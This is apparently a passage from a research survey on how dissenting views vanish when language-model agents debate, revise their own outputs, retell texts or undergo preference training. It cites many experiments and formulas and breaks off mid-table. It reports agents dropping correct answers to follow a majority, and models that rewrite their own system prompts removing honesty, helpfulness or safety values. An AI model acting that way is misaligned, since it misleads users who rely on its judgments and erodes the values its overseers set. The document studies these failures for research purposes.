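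Asking agents directly can also give misleading answers. Brockers and colleagues found that some models, especially Llama 3.1, leaned toward agreeing with both a statement and its negation. Berjawi and colleagues used a related Llama model and recorded opinions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with their fixed agents at the "agree" end. Some of the drift toward that end could come from a habit of agreeing, but that cannot be the only cause, since the agents barely moved on AI regulation when none were fixed.

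The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. Fadel's and Berjawi's agents ran on models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen noted in 2025 that newer releases had already overtaken theirs. Xu's tests come closest, and in them the first exchange reduced diversity only slightly. The more capable models in Brockers's comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, also changed their opinions less. Stronger models may keep assigned views better, but these two also differ from the four open models in training. Newer models don't reliably start with more varied views either, since GPT-5.4's agents were less diverse than those of the older GPT-5 mini.

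## Experiments on why dissenting AI agents give way

Questions with known answers make it easier to tell whether a dissenter that gave way learned something or just followed the others. An agent that gives up a right answer for its peers' shared wrong answer has learned nothing from them. A change from wrong to right is harder to interpret, since an agent that only copies its peers also ends up right whenever they are right.

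Only part of this applies to values. Agents that habitually adopt the most common answer to factual questions probably do the same with value questions, because the prompts look much the same. But agents can also converge on a factual question without influencing one another, since each can recheck the problem and find the same answer. An agent that rechecks the hospital question has only the model's leaning and its own instructions to go by, so agents working alone may agree just because they all drift toward that leaning.

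*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three agents that read one another's answers with the same agents reconsidering alone. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, reading peers' answers raised the share of unanimous groups by 20 percentage points on academic reasoning, 34 on public policy and 37 on moral trade-offs. One trade-off was whether a school should separate pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between top and bottom. So convergence also occurs outside factual tasks, at least when a question offers only two options, as these did.

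### Changing an answer without any peers

Agents often change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the other four agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The researchers sorted the 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question, by the least information with which the agent changed its answer.

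| Pattern | Share of cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision: changed when reconsidering alone | 37% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity: held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 18% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Possible persuasion: held firm in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 9% | 166 | 146 | 175 |

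In another 32 percent of cases the agent never changed its answer, and 3 percent fitted none of these patterns.

Self-revision was the largest category, so a study that counted every change after a debate as conformity would badly overstate how often agents conform. The size of the overstatement would depend on the model. On the same exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

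The categories are approximate, because each agent answered only once per condition and GPT-4o can give different answers to the same prompt. An agent that kept its answer when alone might have changed it on another try. The counts also imply that 581 agents changed their answer when alone but kept it after seeing their peers' answers, either because those answers steadied them or by chance. In total, 37 percent of agents changed their answers when alone, 47 percent after seeing peers' answers, and 51 percent after seeing peers' answers and reasoning, so by this measure peers had a fairly modest effect.

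Agents that changed their answers only after reading reasons did not reliably move toward the truth, and slightly more of them gave up a right answer than switched to one. This is partly because nearly half of the agents that held firm alone on a wrong answer had no peer with the right one. Still, an agent that resists being outnumbered but yields to an argument may have been persuaded by a bad argument, and value questions have no answer key that would reveal this.

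A lone dissenter rarely persuaded others even when it was right. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer. The agent answered correctly 6 percent of the time when none did, 14 percent when one did, 61 percent when two did and 89 percent when three did. An agent that picked a peer at random would have gained 25 percentage points with each additional correct peer. The jump between one and two correct peers looks more like the S-shaped majority-following curve of De Marzo and colleagues.

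### Labels and arguments

Agents in a debate see both their peers' conclusions and the reasons for them. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, separated the two using seven language models from different providers, which judged whether pieces of computer code were correct. Each model gave a first verdict before seeing the others', then read the other six verdicts with short excerpts of their reasons. On 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round and to 99.3 percent after three, while accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent.

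Shu then repeated the first round of debate with parts of it removed. The table compares the results for 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges saw before their second verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdicts, for comparison) | 43% |
| Nothing from peers, only a request for a second careful look | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 90% |
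| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 94% |

About four fifths of the rise happened without any peers. Seeing peers' real verdicts added six percentage points, and seeing their reasons added another four. The judges changed between 10 and 12 percent of their verdicts in all four conditions, so peers had little effect on how often judges changed a verdict and more effect on the direction of the change. Even when the peer verdicts were random, and so carried no information about the code, 89.5 percent of changes went toward the majority shown.

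In one case a judge correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Before the debate, the panel's majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds the majority was wrong about 22, all unanimously, so an arbiter that overturns doubtful majorities would have little evidence of which verdicts to doubt.

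These figures probably understate how much disagreement there was to lose. Shu had to drop any piece of code for which a judge's reply was unreadable, and such replies were much more common when the panel was closely divided.

Using seven different models did not preserve dissent among Shu's judges, although Okawa's artificially biased mixed groups settled at partial agreement. Shu's judges had no such bias and could all recognize working code, so they could converge on the same answer. A mixed panel judging a value question might land between these two results.

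Batra and colleagues seem to contradict Shu on the importance of arguments. They edited peers' messages to contain only the final answer or only the reasoning, and measured how much each version changed the odds that an agent would pick the peer's answer over its own. When Qwen answered questions about values, the answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 4. Reasoning had the larger effect in all three models they tested.

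Differences in design explain most of the conflict between the two results. Batra's team measured how much peers swayed a single agent when at least one of them disagreed with it, while Shu counted how many more panels became unanimous when most panels already agreed. Shu's judges also saw six verdicts at once but at most 400 characters of each peer's reasons. A peer's reasoning usually reveals its answer, so Batra's version without the final answer still conveyed much of the same information.

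Text can also be influential without containing an argument. Hao and colleagues paired a wrong answer from one peer with different kinds of text, using cases they had selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 percent of the time when the answer appeared alone, 78 percent when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87 percent when it came with a plausible but false argument. Generic text did not raise the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adopted the wrong answer 20 percent of the time when it appeared alone, 12 percent with generic text and 37 percent with a false argument.

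The reasons an agent gives for changing its mind may be even less informative. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading what their peers had written, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 49 to 65 percent, depending on the model, already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13 to 35 percent of agents that changed their answer while working alone. For Qwen on moral trade-offs and questions of ethics, the debate figure was 75 to 78 percent. Agents in debates therefore often switched before writing their explanation, which makes it more plausible that Claude and Gemini, in the Reddit debates, took up GPT's values only after changing their verdicts.

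### Two against one

Batra and colleagues studied cases in which three copies of a model first split two to one on a question with a reference answer, factual or otherwise, and then reached agreement. The copies settled on the majority's original answer in 76 percent of these cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 73 percent for Llama 3.1 and 83 percent for Gemma 4.

The majority would prevail two thirds of the time, its starting share, if agents copied each other at random, and every time if they always followed the majority. The observed shares are 6 to 16 percentage points above two thirds, and the 95 percent intervals exclude two thirds for every model, though only just for Llama (67 to 80 percent). The groups therefore tilted toward the majority, but the lone dissenter still prevailed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of those that reached agreement.

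The tilt may not come from agents following the majority. Suppose a model answers "yes" 75 percent of the time and "no" otherwise. When three copies of it split two to one, the majority answer is "yes" 75 percent of the time. If all three then drifted back to the model's usual answer without reading one another, they would end on the initial majority's answer in 75 percent of those splits, about what Batra and colleagues found. This comparison can't separate the majority's influence from the model's own leaning, because with copies of one model both usually favor the same answer.

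The comparison with agents working alone gives clearer evidence of influence. Groups that began split two to one became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often when agents read one another as when they did not. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen groups and Llama groups each ended unanimously on that wrong answer 76 percent of the time after debate, compared with 54 percent for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama without communication.

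Being right helped the lone dissenter surprisingly little. For Qwen and Gemma, the initial majority prevailed about as often in groups that ended with the right answer as in groups that ended with a wrong one. Only the Llama groups differed, having overturned their initial majority in 36 percent of the cases that ended with the right answer and 20 percent of those that ended with a wrong one.

More capable models may be more likely to side with a correct minority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested agents on logic puzzles about which characters are truthful, which always lie and which one is a spy who may do either. The agents debated one character at a time, so the researchers could record whether each agent started in the majority or the minority, and whether it was right. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97 percent of the time.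 Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34 percent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30 percent, but in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 4 percent. Solving a logic puzzle depends on following an argument, though, and it isn't obvious that a stronger model would be equally open to a minority's values.

### From one round to twelve

Most of the disagreement in Shu's panels disappeared in the first round, which accounted for 93 percent of the total rise in unanimity. Batra and colleagues followed 600 questions for twelve rounds and found that later rounds mattered somewhat more. On questions with initial disagreement, 94 to 99 percent of debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with 35 to 37 percent when the same agents worked alone.

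They also calculated how many independent voters a group of three agents was equivalent to. The number is 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents' being right on the same questions. It is 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On initially contested questions, the number for debating groups was between 1.5 and 1.9 after one round. Later rounds removed nearly all the remaining independence, and the number fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve. For agents working alone, it was still between 1.7 and 2.1.

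In the last rounds, between rounds 6 and 11, the debating groups' results moved by only half a percentage point, while the agents wrote about eight million tokens (pieces of words).

Solo agents reached 84 percent unanimity in Shu's study and about 36 percent in Batra's, partly because Shu's figure includes code on which the judges had agreed from the start, while Batra's leaves such questions out. Counted over all 600 questions, Qwen's solo agents also reached 84 percent. The remaining gap probably has to do with randomness, since Batra's team ran its agents at a temperature of 1 and Shu used 0.

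### Traces of the abandoned answer

As described earlier, Ni and Zou found traces of an unstated premise, such as the country where a landmark stands, in agents that had given way. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity in the middle of a network would affect the words the model is about to produce. They had first tried to read the agent's own answer directly, but that failed a basic check in which a coordinator ordered agents to report a certain letter whatever they thought. The agent's own letter came first in none of 1,000 readings.

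The trace weakened over further rounds. In 49 cases where a small Qwen model gave way in every round, the original country was among the model's 100 most likely words more often than an unrelated country, but the difference fell from 0.86 in round 1 to 0.54 in round 3. A difference of 1 would mean that the original country always appeared and the unrelated one never did. This result comes from one model, and the prompts changed too, because Ni and Zou replaced earlier rounds with one-line summaries to stop the agents from answering with words like "correct". Repetition may have weakened the premise, or the shorter record may have made it harder to detect.

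In another test, Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from its prompt, and the original country was still detectable in all four models. These agents could not see what they had said, so the model must have worked out the country again from the question. This suggests that such an agent arrives at its view again rather than secretly keeping it. If an agent speaks for someone who thinks parenthood should not affect who gets the hospital bed, working through the question again would recover the model's leaning, which may not be that person's view.

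In two of the four models, the trace could still affect the answer. Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original country in agents that had given way. The small Qwen model then returned to its first answer in up to 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when they strengthened an unrelated country. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 19 and 9 percent. The intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

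Counting hidden answers instead of stated ones did not make groups more accurate. In free debates among three agents, the most common stated answer after one round was right 71 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, and the most common hidden answer was right 69 to 79 percent of the time. The hidden answers did better only in later rounds of debates with the larger Qwen model, where the accuracy of stated answers collapsed. Ni and Zou could not explain the collapse, but it had little to do with conformity, since almost none of the agents that abandoned a right answer had adopted a peer's.

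Hiding an agent's earlier answer also changed how often it gave way.

| Model | Gave way with its earlier answer visible | Gave way with its earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90% | 71% |

In three of the models, the dissenter was less likely to give way when it had a record of its own position, and in one of them it was much less likely. Batra and colleagues found a similar effect when they relabeled a peer's message as the agent's own previous response without changing the text. All three of their models moved toward the answer in that message.

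This can be reconciled with the fitted formulas discussed earlier, which gave first opinions almost no weight, because in Ni and Zou's test the agent's first answer was also its latest one. After several rounds the two may differ. Once an agent has yielded, its prompt contains its concession instead of its earlier dissent.

### The cost of withholding dissent

When dissenting agents keep quiet, other agents also lose a reason to reconsider their answers. Mansuri and colleagues model this with agents that each have a private answer and a public one. An agent that disagrees with the majority around it states the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. With probability 1 − c, it states its own answer instead, and agents that see the disagreement may reconsider. The net rate at which reconsidering moves agents toward the correct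 answer is γ.

A small correct minority grows if the corrections it prompts outnumber the members it loses, that is, if (1 − c)γ > ca. This holds as long as c stays below a critical rate:

c* = γ/(γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, c* is about 0.55. A correct minority can then take over the group if dissenters withhold their view no more than half the time, but it dies out if they withhold it 60 percent of the time.

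The formula implies much worse prospects for minority values. Mansuri and colleagues define γ as ρ(2r − 1), where ρ is how readily agents reconsider and r is the chance that reconsidering leads to the correct answer. For the hospital question, let r instead be the chance that reconsidering leads an agent to the dissenter's side. If agents who reconsider are equally likely to end on either side, r is one half, so γ and c* are both zero. A small minority then shrinks at any level of withholding, provided that some of the agents who stay silent also change their minds. γ is positive only if the model leans toward the minority's view.

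To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues gave each agent some of the clues to a problem, so that the group could solve it only by sharing them. The further a group's withholding rose above its critical rate, the less discussion helped, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of problems. When they forced agents to withhold every time, discussion barely helped. Forcing agents never to withhold helped only one of four language models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

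Speaking up is therefore not enough if the listeners don't reconsider. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less but more often adopted the majority's answer in private as well. They also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer. Switching their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. Models withheld least often on problems where a single clue could rule out an option. A dissenter on a value question seldom has evidence that decisive, so it may be more likely to stay quiet.

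The way clues were distributed also helps explain why studies disagree on whether debate improves answers. Mansuri's agents each knew something the others didn't. In Hao's tests, every agent saw the same question, and the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time whether the agents had debated fully or reconsidered alone. Wu and colleagues report much larger gains, from 17 to 69 percent on their easiest puzzles, but they compared the final answers only with the agents' first proposals. Their debate made agents work through a puzzle one character at a time, which might have raised accuracy even without other agents.

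### Human groups on the same task

People also give way to majorities, so it matters whether language models do so more. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) examined 100 online groups that had discussed which cards to turn over to test a logical rule. Shao replaced each participant with an agent that started from that person's initial answer and was instructed to defend it. Among the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51 percent of the original discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the replays using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode.

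Restricting the comparison to groups where everyone spoke makes a large difference, because about a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, while agents almost always did. If silent members count as still holding their last recorded answer, only 24 of the 100 human groups reached full agreement, and the gap between humans and agents looks far bigger than it probably is.

The chat and reasoning groups converged for different reasons. Letting agents read their peers' messages raised agreement among the chat groups from 31 to 87 percent, and unanimous wrong answers from 5 to 32 percent. The reasoning groups agreed 91 percent of the time even with these messages hidden, always on the correct cards, so their agents had mostly abandoned the assigned answers and solved the puzzle. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning groups still agreed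 almost every time, but 74 percent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

A small follow-up on a value question found the opposite. Twenty students in Japan discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had hunted for jobs and those who had not started with different opinions, but by the end the distance between the two groups had fallen from 2.6 to 0.6 on Shao's measure. Agents standing in for the students closed only about a third as much of the distance under two of three sets of instructions.

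This conflicts with the 37-point rise in unanimity that Batra and colleagues found on moral trade-offs. Their agents had no assigned opinions and chose between two options, whereas Shao's agents each started from a real student's profile and gave ratings on several scales, which allow partial shifts. But Fadel's agents also had assigned views, and they converged on one side in about half of the runs. Shao's study had only five groups and a single run per condition, so its result is too weak to outweigh Fadel's, but it does show that people can give up more of their differences in a discussion than the agents that represent them.

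## Experiments with a model revising or combining its own outputs

A model can lose a minority value even if it never reads another agent's opinion. When Fadel and colleagues had agents reread only their own earlier reasoning, stance variance still fell by 44 percent. Many everyday systems run similar loops, in which a model revises its own draft, merges several of its own answers or updates its earlier summary. No other agents take part, so any drift must come from the model or the procedure.

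### A chain of learners

Research on how languages change offers the clearest account of how a leaning can take over. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes iterated learning, in which each learner's only evidence is what the previous learner produced. All learners begin with the same prior, the probabilities they give to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Each learner updates these with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 1. The learner then picks one hypothesis at random, according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce evidence for the next learner.

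Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. To see why, suppose a learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability P(h), so that it produces each message d with probability P(d). The next learner then holds h with probability

Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible messages. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all messages under h add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. It gets there from any starting point, as long as each hypothesis has some chance of giving way to the others.

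Griffiths and Kalish work through an example with two languages, and the same numbers can be applied to the hospital bed. Suppose a model reads a note about the bed, infers which patient the writer favored, adopts that view and writes a note for the next model. Before reading, each model gives a 60 percent probability that the writer favored the parent. Half of all notes are vague and fit either side equally well. The rest are clear, but 5 percent of those argue for the wrong side by mistake. After a vague note, a model still gives the young adult's side a probability of 40 percent. After a clear note for the young adult, it gives that side 93 percent.

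The table shows the chance, in percent, that a model favors the young adult if the first model in the chain did.

| Notes passed on | Models draw a view at random from their updated probabilities | Models pick the more probable view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 64 | 48 |
| 2 | 50 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 13 |
| 5 | 41 | 6 |
| Many | 40 | 5 |

If models draw their view at random, a chain that starts with the parent's view also ends at 40 percent for the young adult. Unlike in the copying model described earlier, the minority view never disappears permanently. But after a few notes, a reader who sees the minority view can infer almost nothing about what the original writer thought.

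Picking the more probable view is much harsher on the young adult's side, because every vague note then becomes a vote for the parent. A leaning of 60 to 40 turns into a split of about 95 to 5. Any prior between 50 and 95 percent for the parent gives the same result. Above 95 percent, even a clear note cannot outweigh the prior, so the young adult's side disappears after one step. A language model running at a low temperature behaves somewhat like a learner that picks the most probable view.

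If every note were clear and free of mistakes, each model would recover the writer's view exactly, and the view would last through any number of rounds. The loss also depends on each model seeing only the latest note. Fadel and colleagues' prompts repeated each agent's initial belief in every round, which may be why their solo agents lost little additional variance after the second round.

Language models are not exact Bayesian learners, so the theorem is only a rough guide to their behavior. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues extended the theorem in 2024 to models that learn from their prompts in an approximately Bayesian way, and similar reasoning may apply to loops that change a model's weights.

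### How quickly drafts settle

Self-refinement resembles such a chain. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. To measure the change between two drafts, they counted the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer draft. At the default temperature, the average change closely followed the curve

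Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t is the number of earlier revisions. By this formula, the first revision changes about 6.5 percent of the text, the second 3.0 percent and the third 1.6 percent. The changes then level off at about 0.7 percent, mostly small adjustments to wording and punctuation.

The researchers counted a text as settled once two revisions in a row had each changed less than 2 percent of the characters and altered the word count by less than 3 percent. Every abstract settled, after an average of 2.4 revisions at the default temperature and 1.4 at a temperature of 0. At temperature 0, GPT-5.5 also reached a version of every abstract that it returned unchanged, after an average of 2.6 revisions.

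The study doesn't test values, because the prompt told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, result and number. The model seems to have done so. Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a judge, found the meaning intact in all ten abstracts it checked and preferred the final version each time. A model without that instruction might cut a dissenting clause in its first revision and then settle on a stable text just as quickly.

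This measure might also miss the cut. In a summary of 1,000 characters, changing "most members" to "all members" erases the minority but alters only 0.4 percent of the text, well below the threshold for a settled draft. Wu and colleagues also compared each draft only with other versions of the same abstract, so they could see that each text stopped changing but not whether different texts had become more alike, as a shared prior would make them.

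### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models far more freedom. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In each round, a model drafted new instructions for itself, tried them out in test conversations, and either adopted them or declared it had finished. Some runs asked the model to make itself better, some to make itself happier, and some set no goal. Stroganov ran each combination of model and goal three times, for a total of 54 runs.

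Stroganov searched every adopted prompt for words from four core value families: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty (admitting the limits of one's knowledge). In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one family appeared in one prompt and was missing from the next. Six runs ended after a single prompt and so could not drop a family, which makes it 22 of the 48 runs that could.

The models dropped values in different ways. The Claude models mostly shortened their prompts. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words in the first version to eight in the sixth: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro instead kept adding some values while removing others. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 versions without settling.

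To see whether a model kept returning to the same values, Stroganov compared which of 14 value families appeared in each final prompt. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families they share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap averaged 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models, a gap too large to be chance. But the tendency was weak and varied widely between models, from an overlap of 0.77 among GPT-5.1's prompts to 0.28 among Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

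To test whether these shared values came from the loop or from the model itself, Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, with no system prompt and no loop. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with other models' answers, by margins ranging from 0.03 (Grok 4) to 0.17 (GPT-4o). This fits the idea that repetition brings out a model's existing leanings. The margins are small partly because most models mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 families, which made their answers look alike.

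But every run began with an empty prompt, so none started with a value that went against the model's leaning. A better test would put a minority value in the first prompt, such as "parenthood should never affect medical priority," and track what happens to it.

Counting words can show that a term has disappeared from a text, but not that the value has. "Harmony" contains "harm", so a prompt about "resilient harmony" counts as mentioning safety. A change of wording can also look like a lost value, because GPT-4o often expresses honesty as accuracy or transparency, and neither word is on the honesty list. The count of 22 also includes families that came back in a later version.

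Changing the words in a prompt may also have little effect on a model's behavior. Stroganov generated pairs of answers from GPT-4o, one under an old prompt and one under its replacement, and had GPT-4o judge them blind. It switched its choice in all 20 comparisons when the order of the answers was reversed, so it had no reliable preference. But it was judging the general quality of the answers, and a change in values might show up only on questions where values conflict.

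### Merging a pool of answers

If a model revises a single draft and cuts a view, it has no other draft from which to restore it. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that keeps a pool of answers instead. In the main setup, a model first writes 16 answers to a question. To make each answer in the next pool, a program draws four answers at random from the current pool, and the model uses them to write an improved answer. Sixteen of these merges make up a step, and the process runs for ten steps.

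The method raised a small Qwen3 model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 44 to 73 percent. Self-refinement reached 53 percent, and a majority vote among 160 answers reached 68 percent.

On the same competition problems, Venkatraman and colleagues tracked the diversity of the pool. They converted each answer's reasoning into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between pairs of answers. Diversity rose sharply after the first merge and then declined steadily. It probably rose at first because the prompts became more varied, since the original answers all respond to the same question, while most merged answers respond to the question plus a different set of four answers. After that, reasoning shared by several answers enters more and more of the merges and spreads through the pool.

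Larger subsets speed up this mixing. With 16 answers in the pool, diversity after ten steps was lower when each merge used four answers than when it used two. Accuracy generally improved with larger subsets, although most of the gain came from going from one answer to two. A larger pool preserves more diversity, but good reasoning needs more steps to spread through it. With subsets of four, a pool of 16 stayed more varied than a pool of four.

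Subset size affects whether a view that appears in only one of 16 answers survives. If each merge uses two answers, there is a 12 percent chance that no merge includes the view, and it then drops out unless the model happens to produce it again. If each merge uses four, that chance falls to 1 percent. But each merge that includes the view then also contains three opposing answers instead of one, so a model that follows majorities would be more likely to discard it.

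In mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool stayed roughly constant, while average accuracy climbed toward that share. Correct answers that began in the minority must therefore often have spread. In programming, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell by 6 to 8 percent, so merging sometimes eliminated a problem's last correct solution.

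These results don't show what would happen to opinions, because a model that merges solutions to a mathematics problem can check the steps, which it can't do with an opinion. On the hospital question, a single answer favoring the young adult might spread if the model tended toward that answer and would probably disappear if it didn't.

The random subsets offer some protection against omissions, because a view that one merge leaves out may remain in another. Venkatraman and colleagues contrast their method with a design that starts all new answers from one shared summary of the previous pool. If that summary omitted the young adult's case, every answer in the next pool would start without it.

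### Retelling a text with several viewpoints

The most direct evidence on what survives repetition comes from transmission chains, in which each participant retells the message it received from the previous one. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a text and asked it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. That agent, a fresh copy of the model, received only this message and the same instruction. Each chain had 100 retellings, and they ran 100 chains for each condition.

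When the model retold texts that balanced competing viewpoints, the average number of perspectives fell from 3.0 to 0.91. The retellings also became less likely to present values as being in conflict. Detached analysis replaced the viewpoints, rather than arguments for one side, which suggests a drift toward the model's default way of writing and not toward a majority. Because the originals were balanced, the test had no numerical minority, but it shows that a view can disappear without an opposing view taking its place.

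When a text contained political arguments of different strengths, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. A view with few supporters could therefore survive such a chain if it had a strong argument, but a true minority consideration would be more likely to disappear if it were argued clumsily.

Another chain began with a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, of which an average of 8.8 remained after 100 retellings, and most of the loss came in the first 20. Names, places and the project's cost lasted best, while vote counts, percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly.

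Those fragile details made up much of the story's record of opposition. The council had approved the plan by six votes to three, 27 percent of residents opposed it, and a councilman who voted against it warned of "cost overruns". A retelling could keep his name and the price of the project but lose his reasons and the number of people who agreed with him. The researchers report survival by type of detail, so the opposition's details may have survived somewhat more or less often than average. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details, because the model had only that message to work from.

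Retelling also changes tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that it muted emotion, especially negative emotion about moral wrongs. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that chains pull texts toward a typical level of toxicity more strongly than toward a typical length. A protest could therefore reach its final reader as a mild concern, even if the retellings preserved its content.

The instruction probably affects how much of the original survives. Asking for "the important parts" encourages a model to leave things out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticizes an earlier experiment that told 15 agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", and attributes the high fidelity of their retellings to that wording. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used chains of translations, longer chains tended to distort texts more, but controlling the temperature and using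 restrictive prompts reduced the distortion.

A length limit can remove details from a summary regardless of how important the model rates them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a summary of a user's conversations that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session. After session 8, the user's favorite skincare brand appeared at word 136 of 340. By session 30, new material had pushed it to word 1,164 of 1,255. The next five rewrites all exceeded the length limit, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and the brand disappeared. If a summary put the majority's case first and the dissent last, the same kind of cut could remove the dissent.

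## Theory and experiments on preference training and retraining

In the loops described so far, the models never changed, so a view that dropped out of one discussion could still appear in the next. Training has more lasting effects because it changes how often a model gives each answer to all its later users, and a successor trained on that model's outputs can inherit the change.

### How one round sharpens a majority

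Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training, developers fit the reward model on the assumption that

p = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the answers' rewards. Rearranging gives r(a) − r(b) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a 60 to 40 split among raters becomes a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

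The penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the reference, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. (This β has nothing to do with conformity, for which an earlier formula used the same letter.) In the ideal solution, which maximizes the average reward minus this penalty, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b gives

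trained odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and 60 percent of raters prefer a, the trained model's odds in favor of a are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives that answer 98 percent of the time. A four-to-one split, as in the hospital bed example, becomes about a million to one.

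The same solution holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

With β = 1 and an even reference, the model would match the raters' split exactly. But developers have a reason to want some sharpening, because raters make mistakes. In the dataset of chat preferences that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of this was probably random error. Sharpening removes such errors the way a majority vote does. It also removes minority values, because mistakes and sincere disagreements look the same in the data.

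If developers train on the majority's choice alone, p becomes 1 and the ideal reward gap is infinite, so even β = 1 would not preserve the minority's answer.

The derivation assumes that there are only two answers, the reward model fits the raters perfectly and training reaches the ideal solution. Real training meets none of these assumptions, so 98 percent is not a forecast for any particular system. The predicted direction still seems right. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. It was also more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than the model it was trained from.

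### Ten gentle rounds and one harsh one

To see the effect of repeated rounds, suppose β = 1 and 60 percent of raters prefer answer a in every round. Developers can keep the original model as the reference or reset the reference to the newest model before each round. The table shows the percentage of the time that the model gives the majority's answer, starting from 50 or 30 percent.

| Rounds | Even start, reference kept | Even start, reference reset | 30% start, reference kept | 30% start, reference reset |
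|---|---|---|---|---|
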